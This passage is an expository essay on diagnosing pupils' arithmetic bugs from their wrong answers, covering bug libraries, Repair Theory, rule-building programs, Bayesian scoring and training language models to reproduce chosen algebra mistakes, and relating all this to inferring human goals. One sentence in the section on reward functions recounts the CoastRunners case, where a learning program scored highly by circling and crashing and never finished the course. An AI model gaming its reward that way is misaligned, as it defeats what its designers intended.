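# Inferring Mistaken Beliefs from Errors, and What It Teaches About Inferring Human Goals

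## What a person's mistakes can reveal

Error diagnosis means using a person's wrong answers or failed actions to work out what they believe or which procedure they are following. Teachers do it by eye, and researchers on computer tutoring have tried to automate it since the 1970s. Researchers in artificial intelligence now face a wider version of the problem, because they want machines to learn what people want from their actions, including their mistakes.

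*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a simple case from arithmetic, in which a pupil adds 328 and 917 and gets 1345 instead of 1245. This sum alone could be a careless slip, but a single faulty rule explains both it and the pupil's other work. After carrying a 1, the pupil never resets the carry to zero. In the units column, 8 + 7 makes 15, so the pupil writes 5 and carries 1. In the tens column, 2 + 1 plus the carried 1 makes 4, with nothing new to carry. The pupil then adds the old 1 again in the hundreds column and gets 13 instead of 12. Brown and colleagues point out that a child who keeps track of carries on their fingers could make this mistake just by forgetting to bend the fingers back.

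The rule is still a guess. We can test it by using it to predict the pupil's answers to sums we didn't use to form it, such as those in the last two rows below.

| Sum | Right answer | Answer if the carry never resets |
|---|---|---|
| 41 + 9 | 50 | 50 |
| 328 + 917 | 1245 | 1345 |
| 989 + 52 | 1041 | 1141 |
| 66 + 887 | 953 | 1053 |
| 216 + 13 | 229 | 229 |
| 446 + 815 (new) | 1261 | 1361 |
| 201 + 399 (new) | 600 | 700 |

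Two of the sums come out right despite the fault, because 216 + 13 needs no carry and 41 + 9 ends before the leftover 1 can affect the answer. Predicting the new sums correctly would not quite prove the guess either. Every wrong answer in the table is exactly 100 too large, so a pupil who added an extra 100 to any sum that involved carrying and reached the hundreds column would produce the same seven answers. That rule is stranger, but excluding it takes a longer sum, such as 1328 + 1917, where the unreset carry gives 4345 and the extra 100 gives 3345.

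Brown and colleagues describe a team of teachers who settled on an explanation too early while playing BUGGY, a computer game in which a program imitates a pupil with a hidden fault in their arithmetic. The program gave 13 as the answer to 17 + 5. After two more sums, the team decided that the pupil adds the carry digit to the units digit and writes down the result (7 + 5 = 12, and 1 + 2 = 3). That rule gives 51 for 21 + 39, but the program answered 15. Adding all the digits, regardless of column, gives both 13 and 15. Brown and colleagues write that the results of tutoring a real child based on the team's first belief would have been "probably disastrous".

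Such cases also occur in real classrooms. For much of a school year, the teacher of another pupil in the same report thought his errors were random. In fact, whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit. On a word problem that required adding 2975 and 1828, he set up the sum correctly but answered 3191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. Brown and colleagues came to think of students as "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedure.

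### Slips, bugs, misconceptions and gaps

"Mistake" is a loose word, and an observer who takes one sort of mistake for another will expect the wrong behaviour next time.

A slip is a one-off error by someone who knows the right procedure. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined it as an action that the person did not intend. For example, someone who can subtract but writes 7 − 3 = 5 has slipped. VanLehn (1987) observes in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* that both experts and learners make slips. An observer therefore learns little from a slip about what the person knows.

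A bug is an exactly defined faulty procedure. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) require an attributed bug to predict both which problems a person will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. They also require it to generate the answers to an entire test before an observer may say that it exists. The most frequent subtraction bug listed by Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989), in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*, is to take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. A pupil with this bug would answer 57 for 81 − 38.

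A misconception is a false belief about the subject matter. It may cause one bug or several. If every worked example a pupil has seen needs borrowing (taking a ten from the next column), the pupil might conclude that borrowing is an essential part of subtraction, and would then borrow in every column, even where it isn't needed. Brown and VanLehn take this example from earlier work by Young and O'Shea.

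People also make mistakes because they lack knowledge. VanLehn's *Student Modelling* (1987) distinguishes misconceptions, which only the student has, from missing conceptions, which only the expert has. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives a medical example in which a junior doctor fails to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that such patients need an adjustment. A doctor who had considered the matter and firmly believed that kidney disease makes no difference to the dose would behave the same way.

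Researchers disagree about how often a misconception causes a bug. Langley and colleagues think it natural to suppose that faulty understanding produces faulty procedures, and they want teachers to treat the misconception wherever possible. They acknowledge that experiments by Resnick and Omanson point the other way, but judge that evidence too weak to make them give up the view. VanLehn's description of the classroom fits better with the opposing view. He writes that most pupils treat written arithmetic as an arbitrary shuffling of symbols with almost no meaning, and a pupil like that could pick up a faulty procedure without believing anything false about numbers. He also insists that a bug is only a notation for systematic errors and does not explain them. It is therefore safer to infer a bug than a misconception. An observer can check the bug digit by digit against the pupil's answers,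 whereas the misconception usually rests on a plausible story about how the bug arose.

### Working backwards from behaviour

All these diagnoses use the same kind of inference. What a person does depends on their goal, their beliefs, the procedure they follow and chance. The observer sees the behaviour and infers the rest. VanLehn describes diagnosis as the inverse of problem solving, because a solver starts with knowledge and a problem and produces a solution, while a diagnostician starts with the problem and the solution and tries to recover the knowledge.

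People do the same thing constantly outside the classroom. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) model it as running a theory of planning in reverse, from actions to the beliefs and desires that caused them. They call the problem ill-posed because actions alone do not determine their causes, so the observer must rely on considerable prior knowledge about what people tend to want and think.

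Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, states how prior knowledge and observation combine:

$$P(h \mid a, s) = \frac{P(a \mid h, s)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(a \mid h', s)\,P(h')}$$

Here $s$ stands for the situations the person was in (the sums on the page), $a$ for what they did (the answers), and $h$ for one hypothesis about their combination of goal, beliefs and procedure.

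The prior, $P(h)$, is the probability the observer gave to hypothesis $h$ before seeing any of the behaviour. In *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012) use the rule to infer learners' false beliefs about the effects of their actions. They note that the prior can encode which misconceptions are common.

The likelihood, $P(a \mid h, s)$, is the probability that a person who fitted hypothesis $h$ would have taken actions $a$ in situations $s$. This term accounts for chance. In the model from *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), for instance, a person usually takes the action they intended but, with some fixed probability, takes another available action at random.

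The left-hand side, the posterior, is how strongly the observer should believe a hypothesis after seeing the evidence. The denominator adds up prior times likelihood for every hypothesis on the observer's list, so that the posteriors sum to one. An observer who has left out the true explanation will therefore still divide all their confidence among the false ones.

Some invented numbers show why repetition matters so much. Suppose that 2 pupils in 100 never reset the carry, and that the other 98 know how to add but would each slip and write 1345 for 328 + 917 once in 200 attempts. After that single answer, the odds that the pupil has the bug are 0.02 × 1 to 0.98 × 0.005, or about 4 to 1. If the same pupil then answers 1141 to 989 + 52, and that slip is equally rare and independent of the first, the odds rise above 800 to 1.

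### An error needs a standard

Inferring anything from a person's errors requires first deciding what counts as an error. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts*, a review of education research, adopts a definition of error as deviation from a standard. Reason's chapter distinguishes errors by what the person deviates from. In a slip or a memory lapse, people depart from their own intention. In what Reason calls a mistake proper, they do what they intended, but the plan was not a good way to reach the goal.

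Norman gives an example of an error that can't be recognised without knowing the intention. He means to drive from the university to the fish store, but the route is almost the same as his route home. He misses the one place where the routes diverge and finds himself at home "fishless". A neighbour watching the car pull in would see nothing wrong, because the same drive would have been correct if he had meant to go home.

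In school arithmetic, the worksheet sets the goal and anyone can compute the right answer, so an observer can tell that 1345 is wrong without knowing why the pupil wrote it. Rafferty and colleagues likewise study tasks with a known goal, such as winning a level of a game, so the observer has to infer only the learner's beliefs.

In daily life, an observer may not know a person's goal or the right way to reach it. Baker and colleagues imagine a woman walking down a street who suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic path to her original destination, or she may have changed her mind about where to go. She may also have just posted a letter, unseen, and be rushing to her next errand, in which case her path was efficient throughout and she made no error. The observer has to infer simultaneously what she wants and whether she has made a mistake, and a guess about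 one changes which answers are plausible for the other.

### From a pupil's sums to what people want

In machine learning, a reward function describes what a person wants by giving a numerical value to each outcome or action. A policy specifies what the person does in each situation. The planner is the process, flawed or not, that turns the person's reward function and beliefs into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this relation as $p(R) = \pi$, where the planner $p$ takes the reward function $R$ and returns the policy $\pi$. The planner includes all of the person's rationality and biases.

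The pupil who doesn't reset the carry fits this scheme. Let $R$ be 1 if the pupil writes the correct total and 0 otherwise. Then $\pi$ is what the pupil would write for every possible sum, and $p$ is the pupil's way of adding, including the carry error. A tutor knows $R$ and looks for the fault in $p$.

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the other unknown, the reward function, from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine has a reward function and learns a policy that earns a high reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem for observed behaviour that is optimal, which amounts to assuming in advance that the planner makes no mistakes. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) drops that condition and defines the problem as inferring the reward function of an agent, human or machine,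 given its policy or observed behaviour.

The reward functions that engineers write by hand often fail to match what they meant. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which a learning program found that it could score highly by driving in circles and crashing, and never finished the course. Inferring the reward function from people's behaviour is one way to avoid guessing at it. Copying the behaviour would be more direct, but a machine that copied the pupil would also copy the leftover carry. A reward function is also more useful when the machine has to outperform people or work in surroundings where nobody has shown it what to do.

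Inferring people's goals is difficult because their failings are not random. People plan only so far ahead, forget things and hold false beliefs. A common remedy in inverse reinforcement learning is to assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and to treat the rest as noise. This describes slips well but not bugs, because a person with a bug repeats the same bad action, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated bad actions lead to wrong inferences. Under this assumption, a system that watched the pupil write 1345 every time 328 + 917 came up would find that the best explanation was that the pupil wants to write 1345. If the pupil then asked for help, the system would supply that number. To do better, it must consider that the pupil may want the right total but add wrongly. The system can't tell from the pupil's answers which explanation is right, since Armstrong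 and Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of a person's policy does not determine how to divide it into a planner and a reward function.

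## Listing the mistakes a person might be making

Before applying Bayes' rule, an observer needs a list of possible explanations, which for a pupil's arithmetic errors are faulty procedures. Researchers have collected these from children's written work, made them by editing the correct procedure, derived them from a theory of how pupils get stuck, and assembled them from small parts. A longer list is more likely to include the procedure the pupil actually used, but it takes longer to search and includes procedures no child would follow.

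### Libraries of known bugs

BUGGY, the game in which teachers look for a program's hidden arithmetic fault, runs on what Brown and colleagues call a procedural network. The network breaks a skill into subprocedures and links each one to the others it uses. Subtraction, at the top, uses procedures for setting out the problem, moving from column to column and subtracting within a column. Subtracting within a column uses procedures such as borrowing, crossing out a zero to write 9, and looking up a subtraction fact. The breakdown ends at actions the designers treat as basic, such as recognising or writing a digit.

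Each subprocedure has a purpose and at least one method, a small program that carries it out. The designers store faulty methods alongside the correct one, on average two or three for each correct subprocedure. BUGGY imitates a pupil with a bug by replacing the correct method with a faulty one, leaving the rest of the network alone, and working through the problem. For example, one faulty method for setting out a problem lines up the numbers on the left, which turns 185 − 13 into 185 − 130 and gives 55. For 15300 − 9522, Brown and colleagues list more than twenty wrong answers that bugs in their network produce.

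Different skills can share a subprocedure, so the same error can turn up in different kinds of work. The boy who wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit when adding did the same when multiplying. For 68 × 46, he began with 8 × 6 = 48 and wrote down the 4. If addition and multiplication use the same carrying procedure, a single fault accounts for both errors. But the network can only contain faults in steps that its designers included. Brown and colleagues mention a pupil who writes 9s and later misreads them as 7s. A network with no step for copying out the problem could not represent this error.

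The main drawback of this approach is the labour of finding the bugs. Brown and colleagues had no automatic way to generate faulty methods, so people had to work them out from children's answers. VanLehn reports that hand analysis of several thousand subtraction tests produced a library of 104 bugs for DEBUGGY, a later program that diagnoses real pupils. Counts vary between reports. Brown and VanLehn counted 89 observed subtraction bugs in 1980, while VanLehn's *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (1983) gives 76. By 1980 only a few new bugs were turning up, which suggests that the library was nearly complete for subtraction.

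That work doesn't carry over to other subjects. VanLehn cites separate studies that found 68 bugs in adding fractions, 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers, and several dozen in solving simple linear equations. Older books can save some of the effort, since educational researchers were cataloguing children's "bad habits" in arithmetic in the 1920s.

The following bugs are among the eleven most common in subtraction. The examples and frequencies are from Langley and colleagues, who took the frequencies from VanLehn's analysis.

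| Bug | What the pupil does | Example | Right answer | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller from larger | Takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 81 − 38 = 57 | 43 | 124 |
| Stops borrow at zero | Adds the ten but takes nothing away when the next digit is zero | 404 − 187 = 227 | 217 | 67 |
| Borrow across zero | Skips over the zero and borrows from the digit beyond it | 904 − 237 = 577 | 667 | 51 |
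| 0 − N = N | Copies the lower digit when the upper one is zero | 50 − 23 = 33 | 27 | 40 |
| Borrow no decrement | Adds the ten but never reduces the next digit | 62 − 44 = 28 | 18 | 22 |
| Borrow from zero | Changes the zero to 9 but borrows from nothing beyond it | 306 − 187 = 219 | 119 | 15 |
| 0 − N = 0 | Writes zero when the upper digit is zero | 50 − 23 = 30 | 27 | 12 |

Nearly all subtraction errors involve borrowing. Some bugs are also much more common than others, and smaller-from-larger makes up almost a third of the total for the eleven most common. A short library of bugs would therefore explain a good share of pupils' errors, and the counts can serve as priors. Researchers may have to read hundreds of tests to find one more rare bug.

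Pupils can also have several bugs at once. VanLehn describes one who answered 78 to 306 − 138, which is what the borrow-across-zero bug produces, but also answered 24 to 34 − 14, where there is nothing to borrow. The pupil's second bug was to write N for N − N. A library of 104 bugs yields 5,356 possible pairs and 182,104 possible sets of three. Bugs also don't combine independently. A pupil who lines up numbers on the left will eventually face a problem like 185 − 750, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the pupil might then start borrowing in the opposite direction or taking the smaller digit from the larger. VanLehn warns that if a pupil's actual bug is missing from the library, the program may fit the answers with a combination of other bugs and misdiagnose the pupil.

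### Editing a correct set of rules

In 1981, Young and O'Shea tried to derive children's errors from the correct procedure. According to *Production system model of skill-correction*, a set of lecture notes on their work, the standard theory was that faulty arithmetic came from forgotten number facts, made worse by things like fatigue, carelessness and poor layout. Young and O'Shea, like Brown and colleagues, attributed the errors to the procedure instead.

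They wrote the standard method of subtraction as a production system, a collection of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". Deleting one or two rules was often enough to reproduce a common bug. This works because the rules are fairly independent, so the others still run when one is missing, though the answer may be wrong. BUGGY's network stops running when a piece is missing, so its designers had to write a faulty replacement for every piece they wanted to break.

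Deleting rules alone did not produce all the errors, so for some of them Young and O'Shea had to add rules that applied ordinary subtraction steps under the wrong conditions. Langley and colleagues point out that a diagnostic program that relied on a stock of such rules would start to resemble a bug library again.

In the Leeds Modelling System, a program for diagnosing errors in school algebra, Sleeman and Smith included both the correct rules for solving equations and incorrect ones called mal-rules. A typical mal-rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, rewriting $A(Bx + C)$ as $ABx + C$. A pupil who follows it but makes no other mistake will turn $2(x + 4) = 14$ into $2x + 4 = 14$ and answer $x = 5$ instead of $x = 3$.

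*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tabulates about twenty mal-rules from this line of research. Several apply to the last step of solving almost any linear equation, where the pupil has $Ax = B$ and needs to divide by $A$. Given $2x = 6$, a pupil following one of these rules might divide 2 by 6 and get 1/3, ignore the 2 and get 6, add the two numbers and get 8, or subtract 6 from 2 and get −4.

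Brown and VanLehn found edited rules a weak explanation of errors. Not every edit yields a bug that children have, so the researcher has to choose the edits that do. They thought that success at this mostly shows that the notation is flexible. The choice is limited by the need for a plausible story about how a child might have come to follow the edited rule, but Brown and VanLehn could invent several such stories for each bug. They wanted a theory that would produce the bugs children have and no others.

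### Deriving bugs from missing knowledge

Brown and VanLehn's Repair Theory starts with a pupil who lacks part of the correct procedure and so reaches a step they can't carry out, called an impasse. A computer program would typically halt there, but a child is more likely to improvise a step, called a repair.

The problem 538 − 274, whose correct answer is 264, shows how the theory derives the most common subtraction bug. The derivation starts by deleting the rule for borrowing when the upper digit is too small. The units column still works, since 8 − 4 = 4. In the tens column, the pupil faces 3 − 7. Without the borrowing rule, the rule for ordinary columns applies, which is to take 7 from 3. But taking a difference has the precondition that the lower digit is not larger than the upper one, so the pupil is at an impasse.

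The theory then applies each of a short list of repairs. A pupil might skip the step, give up on the problem, go back to the last point where there was a choice, carry out the step in a different place, or borrow an action from a similar situation. Brown and VanLehn regard these as special cases of strategies that people use for all sorts of problems. One repair is to swap the two digits. The pupil computes 7 − 3, writes 4, and finishes with 5 − 2 = 3 in the hundreds column, for an answer of 344.

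Finally, the repair must satisfy a set of critics, which are conditions that worked sums normally meet, such as having no blank in the middle of the answer and no more than one digit in each column. Brown and VanLehn think children pick up most of these by watching the teacher work examples. Swapping the digits violates no critic, so the theory predicts a bug in which the pupil always takes the smaller digit from the larger.

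Other repairs to the same impasse give other procedures. A different deletion also gives other procedures. If the pupil reduces the next digit when borrowing but forgets to add the ten, the pupil still gets stuck on 3 − 7, but with a 4 in the hundreds column instead of a 5.

| Repair | Answer to 538 − 274 if the borrowing rule is missing | Answer if only the adding of ten is missing |
|---|---|---|
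| Swap the digits | 344 | 244 |
| Write zero | 304 | 204 |
| Skip the column | 3_4 | 2_4 |
| Give up | 4 | 4 |

A child with no memorised answer for 3 − 7 may answer 0 because they go back to counting objects, and someone who has three apples and loses seven has none left.

Both answers with a blank in the middle violate a critic, so the theory rules out the procedures that produce them. Brown and VanLehn want to rule out the procedure behind 2_4. They call it a star-bug, after the star linguists put in front of sentences that speakers find unacceptable, because expert diagnosticians agree it is too absurd for any pupil ever to have. A pupil who has learned to borrow, even across zeros, has seen too many finished sums to leave a blank in one. But some pupils really do leave a blank where they should have borrowed, as in 3_4, and the critic excludes that bug too. Brown and VanLehn suspect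 that these pupils are too early in the curriculum to have acquired the critic. They still chose to exclude the bug, because a theory whose critics could be switched on and off to suit each case would fit almost anything.

Some star-bugs come from deleting the wrong rule. A pupil who knew the special method for borrowing from a zero but had lost the rule for reducing an ordinary digit would answer 3075 − 1298 with 2787 instead of 1777, because they would change the digit they borrowed from only when it was zero. Since pupils learn the ordinary case first, Brown and VanLehn forbid deleting a general rule while a special case of it remains.

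Star-bugs matter because a theory could trivially produce every observed bug by producing every possible procedure. To explain the bugs, a theory must also rule some procedures out. The list of star-bugs is the weak point, because it rests on expert opinion. Brown and VanLehn's collection of observed bugs was still incomplete, so they could not treat every unobserved procedure as impossible.

The theory generated 33 procedures. One was correct subtraction, 21 were known bugs, ten were procedures nobody had yet observed, and one was a star-bug, in which the pupil borrows perfectly but never moves past the units column. When Brown and VanLehn first tested the theory in September 1979, only 16 of the 33 were known bugs. By December, 21 were. Finding predicted bugs in new data is better evidence for the theory than accounting for bugs its designers already knew. VanLehn also reports that adding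 the predictions to DEBUGGY's library gave a much better fit to some pupils' answers.

However, the theory missed 68 of the 89 observed bugs. Its coverage is somewhat better than the raw count makes it look, because it produces the three most common bugs in the table of frequencies. It does not produce the fourth, 0 − N = N. A pupil with that bug borrows normally except when the upper digit is zero, and Brown and VanLehn could find no deletion that would create an impasse only in that case.

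They tried extending the theory by letting nine hand-picked conditions, such as "the upper digit is zero", trigger an impasse at any of several points in the procedure, and coverage rose to 43 bugs. They left this extension out because they had chosen the conditions to fit the data, which made the conditions nearly as arbitrary as a list of the bugs. They also didn't know how many star-bugs it would generate.

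Their restraint follows from a rule that any repair must be available at any impasse. One observed bug gives 4323 for 7654 − 31, because the pupil keeps subtracting the 3 after the lower number has run out of digits. Explaining it requires a repair that looks to the right for a usable digit. But then a pupil who can't borrow from a zero should sometimes look to the right too, and reduce the column that needed the ten. No one had seen a child do that. Unlike a new entry in a bug library, every addition to the theory therefore makes further predictions that may turn out false.

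Brown and VanLehn meant deletion as a stand-in, not as a claim that pupils learn the whole procedure and then forget a piece of it. Many of the pupils in their data had not yet reached the relevant lesson. VanLehn later replaced deletion with a model of learning. He notes that American schools typically teach subtraction in about ten lessons over three years, each adding a small piece. His model builds a procedure from such a sequence of lessons, and he judges the model by whether the procedures it acquires, including faulty ones, match those of real pupils.

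### Building bugs from parts

A diagnostic program can also construct a bug to fit the pupil instead of choosing from a list. Langley and Ohlsson (1984), in *Automated Cognitive Modeling*, presented such a program, called ACM. It starts with rules that are far too general and adds conditions until they reproduce the pupil's answers. The approach assumes that pupils take the right sorts of action but at the wrong times. For subtraction, Langley and colleagues gave ACM seven actions, including adding ten to a digit, reducing a digit by one, writing the difference between two digits and moving to the next column.

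In one example, a pupil answers 612 to 885 − 297. ACM first searches for a sequence of actions that ends in this answer, and finds one that computes 7 − 5, then 9 − 8, then 8 − 2. It treats each of these actions as an example of what the pupil does, and each alternative that would have led away from the answer, such as 5 − 7, as an example of what the pupil doesn't do. Then it looks for conditions that separate the two groups. The first digit is the larger one in all three subtractions, but it is the upper one only in the hundreds column. ACM therefore keeps the condition "the first digit is larger" and drops "the first digit is on top". In this way it constructs the smaller-from-larger bug without needing a description of it in advance.

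VanLehn estimates how many bugs such a program can represent. If it has $A$ actions, and $P$ predicates (simple tests such as "this digit is zero") from which to build conditions, the number of distinct bugs is about

$$A \times 2^{P}$$

because each predicate is either part of the condition or not. Seven actions and, say, ten predicates would give 7 × 1,024 = 7,168 bugs from only 17 parts, before counting pupils who have more than one. A library of 104 looks small beside that. But the formula counts every combination, including any number of star-bugs, and nothing in it reflects what children find natural.

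Someone still has to choose the parts, and the choice limits what the program can find. ACM treats adding ten and reducing the next digit as separate actions. If its designers had combined them into a single "borrow" action, it could not have modelled a pupil who does one without the other, and many observed errors involve doing only one of the two. Breaking the actions down further would allow finer descriptions but make the search much larger.

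Langley and colleagues estimated that ACM would have to examine about a hundred million states for a four-column sum if it considered every legal action. At a hundredth of a second each, this would take more than eleven days. They cut the time to about a minute by forbidding actions that seemed psychologically implausible, such as reducing the same digit twice in a row. But these restrictions also left ACM unable to represent some real errors, such as VanLehn's finding that some pupils reduce a digit in the bottom row when they borrow.

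Langley and colleagues tested ACM on the eleven most common subtraction bugs. For each bug, they gave it twenty problems with the answers that a perfectly consistent pupil would write, and ACM produced a plausible set of rules every time. They had not yet tried it on the answers of real pupils, who make slips and sometimes switch between bugs. The result therefore shows that ACM's parts are sufficient to build the common bugs, but not that ACM could find them in an ordinary child's test paper.

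Even on clean data, the rules ACM builds may not describe what the pupil does. A pupil with the borrow-from-zero bug changes the zero to a 9. ACM has no action for writing a 9, so its version adds ten to the zero and then reduces the ten by one. The answers are identical, but a teacher who used the model to explain the error would be describing a step the pupil never took.

The rules also don't identify what a pupil has failed to understand. Langley and colleagues sketched, but had not yet built, a version that would list misconceptions directly by linking each condition in the correct rules to a principle of arithmetic. For example, the condition that the first digit must be on top expresses the principle that one takes the lower number from the upper. Removing this condition models a pupil who violates that principle and whose answers show the smaller-from-larger bug. The list of candidates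 would be short because it would contain only errors that have an interpretation, but any error that broke none of the stated principles would go unexplained.

Later researchers looked for a compromise between fixed libraries and construction from scratch. In *Using Theory Revision to Model Students and Acquire Stereotypical Errors*, Baffes and Mooney proposed modeling each student by revising a theory of the subject matter, and collecting the errors that many students share.

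### Training language models to make a chosen mistake

A researcher can also represent a candidate explanation with a language model. Instead of writing a program that makes a certain mistake, the researcher trains a model on examples of it, then has the model predict how a pupil who makes that mistake would answer a new problem. Liu and colleagues studied what this training requires. They call the mistakes misconceptions, but they trained the models on mal-rules, which are bugs in the sense used so far.

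Liu and colleagues generated the training examples with a program that sorts linear equations into 16 types. A correct step turns an equation into one of a simpler type, and a mal-rule replaces that step with a wrong one, much as BUGGY swaps in a faulty method. The researchers first trained three small open models, with four to eight billion parameters, on correct solutions until each solved at least 90% of the problems. They then trained each model on up to 3,200 worked examples of a single mal-rule.

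As the models became better at reproducing the mal-rule, they solved fewer problems correctly, even on types of equation to which the rule does not apply. This is a serious defect in a simulated pupil. A child who mishandles brackets may solve equations without brackets perfectly well, and a diagnosis depends on predicting both the errors and the correct answers. BUGGY avoids this problem because it replaces one subprocedure and leaves the others unchanged, whereas training a language model to make one mistake may also change how it solves other problems.

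Mixing in correct solutions largely fixed this problem. As little as one correct example for every four examples of the mal-rule could be enough for a model to make the mistake where the mal-rule applied and work correctly elsewhere. One mal-rule, for example, multiplies only the last term in a bracket, turning $2(x + 4)$ into $x + 8$. With correct examples included, the model still reproduced that error more than 90% of the time.

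Training the models on ten mal-rules at once did no more damage than training them on one. When Liu and colleagues did this with 100 to 800 examples of each mal-rule, accuracy on correct solutions rose from 93% to 98% while the models learned to reproduce the errors. They hypothesize that seeing many kinds of error helps a model distinguish right steps from wrong ones. However, the models needed a lot of data. With 80 examples of each mal-rule, only one of the ten passed the 90% mark, and a single class would probably not produce even that many examples of a rare mistake.

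This method still needs a list of known mistakes, because every training example came from a mal-rule that earlier researchers had identified and Liu and colleagues had programmed. Real pupils' work can't easily replace these examples, since the training depended on having each step of the solution and school assessments usually record only the final answer. When Liu and colleagues removed the steps and kept only the wrong final answers, no model reproduced the mistakes even 30% of the time, however many examples it was trained on.

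## Matching a record of answers to a mistaken procedure

A bug is a procedure, so a program can carry it out. To diagnose a pupil, the program works through the test with each bug on its list and compares the results with the pupil's answers. If pupils never slipped and had only one bug each, it could stop at the first perfect match. In practice, it has to decide how many mismatches to allow, whether to combine bugs, and whether any candidate fits well enough to report.

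### Scoring the candidates

Suppose a pupil gives the four answers in the second column below. The other columns show what two common bugs and the correct procedure would produce.

| Sum | Pupil's answer | Smaller from larger | 0 − N = N | Correct procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 − 38 | 57 | 57 | 43 | 43 |
| 50 − 23 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 27 |
| 62 − 44 | 22 | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| 79 − 25 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

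Taking the smaller digit from the larger explains all four answers, the rule 0 − N = N explains two, and correct subtraction explains one. Bayes' rule turns these counts into odds. The calculation assumes that on each sum a pupil has a 95% chance of writing the answer their procedure gives, and a 0.5% chance of writing each of ten other answers by a slip. If slips on different sums are independent, the likelihood of the whole record under a given procedure is the product of the four probabilities.

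| Candidate | Matches | Calculation | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller from larger | 4 | 0.95⁴ | 0.81 |
| 0 − N = N | 2 | 0.95² × 0.005² | 0.000023 |
| Correct procedure | 1 | 0.95 × 0.005³ | 0.00000012 |

Each answer that a candidate predicts, and that would otherwise count as a slip, multiplies the candidate's likelihood by 0.95 ÷ 0.005, or 190. Smaller-from-larger predicts two more answers than 0 − N = N, so the record is 190², or 36,100, times as probable under it. It predicts three more answers than correct subtraction, which makes the record 190³, or nearly seven million, times as probable as under correct subtraction.

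Priors make little difference against ratios of this size. In a collection of 1,147 subtraction papers reported by VanLehn, a program classed 351 as correct subtraction with at most some slips, and 103 as smaller-from-larger with no other bug. These counts give prior odds of about 3.4 to 1 in favor of the correct procedure over smaller-from-larger, but after four answers the odds are about two million to 1 against it.

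Nobody should take the two million literally. It depends on slips being independent, and a pupil who can borrow but is rushing to finish might take the smaller digit from the larger three times running out of the same haste. The odds also compare only the three procedures in the table. And the last sum contributed nothing to them, because all three candidates predict 54. (Picking sums on which the candidates disagree is a problem of its own.)

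An observer who suspects that the list of procedures is incomplete could add a catch-all candidate for the missing ones, which gives every two-digit answer the same 1% chance. For the pupil above, the catch-all has a likelihood of 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million, far lower than that of smaller-from-larger. But if a pupil's four answers matched none of the listed procedures, each procedure would need four slips to explain them, with a likelihood of 0.005⁴. The catch-all would then be 16 times as likely as any of them, and the program should report that it can't identify the pupil's procedure.

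### Searching through combinations of bugs

Scoring three candidates is easy, but a program can't work out the combined effect of a pupil's bugs by adding up their separate effects. VanLehn illustrates this with two bugs, smaller-from-larger and 0 − N = 0 (writing zero when the upper digit is zero).

| Bugs | 50 − 28 | 712 − 56 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 − N = 0 alone | 30 | 706 |
| Smaller from larger alone | 38 | 744 |
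| Both together | 30 | 744 |
| Correct answer | 22 | 656 |

On 712 − 56, a pupil with only the zero bug borrows for the units column. That reduces the 1 in the tens column to 0, which triggers the bug. A pupil who also takes the smaller digit from the larger never borrows, so the 1 stays a 1 and the zero bug is not triggered. A program therefore has to run the two bugs together to find the answer they produce.

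Brown and Burton's first diagnostic program, which shared the name BUGGY with the game, did this work in advance. It took 55 bugs, formed all of their roughly 3,000 pairs, and worked out the answer that every bug and pair would produce for every problem on the test. It then arranged the results in a tree, with the possible answers to the first problem as the top branches, the answers to the second as the branches below them, and so on, down to leaves that each held a diagnosis. A pupil's answers traced a path through the tree. If a slip put the pupil on the wrong path, the program searched for the leaf that required the fewest slips. Under the simple model above, where each slip lowers the likelihood by the same factor of 190, the diagnosis with the fewest slips also has the highest likelihood.

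A tree built from pairs of bugs can't represent a pupil who has three or four, and Burton had found pupils with four by studying their papers by hand. VanLehn calculates that covering such pupils this way would require about nine million combinations of bugs and a tree with trillions of nodes.

DEBUGGY, Burton's later program, builds combinations of bugs only as it needs them. It starts by running the bugs singly and keeping those that explain at least some of the pupil's answers, perhaps ten. It pairs these with each other and with bugs from a stored list of those that are hard to spot because other bugs tend to hide them. That makes perhaps 200 candidates. DEBUGGY runs them all, keeps the ones that best match the pupil's answers, and combines those again. When another round brings no improvement, it gives the best combination as its diagnosis. The search can reach sets of four or five bugs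 without examining most of the possible sets.

The stored list deals with a weakness of any search that starts from a shortlist. A bug that matches few answers by itself can still be part of the right combination. If the program drops that bug in the first round, it never tries the combination.

Combining bugs also makes it easier to fit any set of answers, including one full of slips. The prior gives an observer a reason to prefer the simpler diagnosis. Suppose that 1 in 100 pupils with a certain bug also has a particular second bug, so that the odds against the second bug are 99 to 1 before the test. If adding it explains one more answer and spoils none, the evidence favours the pair by a factor of 190, and the odds in favour of the pupil having both are less than 2 to 1. If it explains two more answers, those odds are about 365 to 1. One extra match is therefore weak support for an extra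 bug.

DEBUGGY must also determine which mismatches to attribute to slips. According to VanLehn, its designers refined its model of slips while analysing the work of thousands of pupils. When even the best set of bugs leaves too many answers unexplained, the program classes the errors as unanalysable.

### How many pupils received a diagnosis

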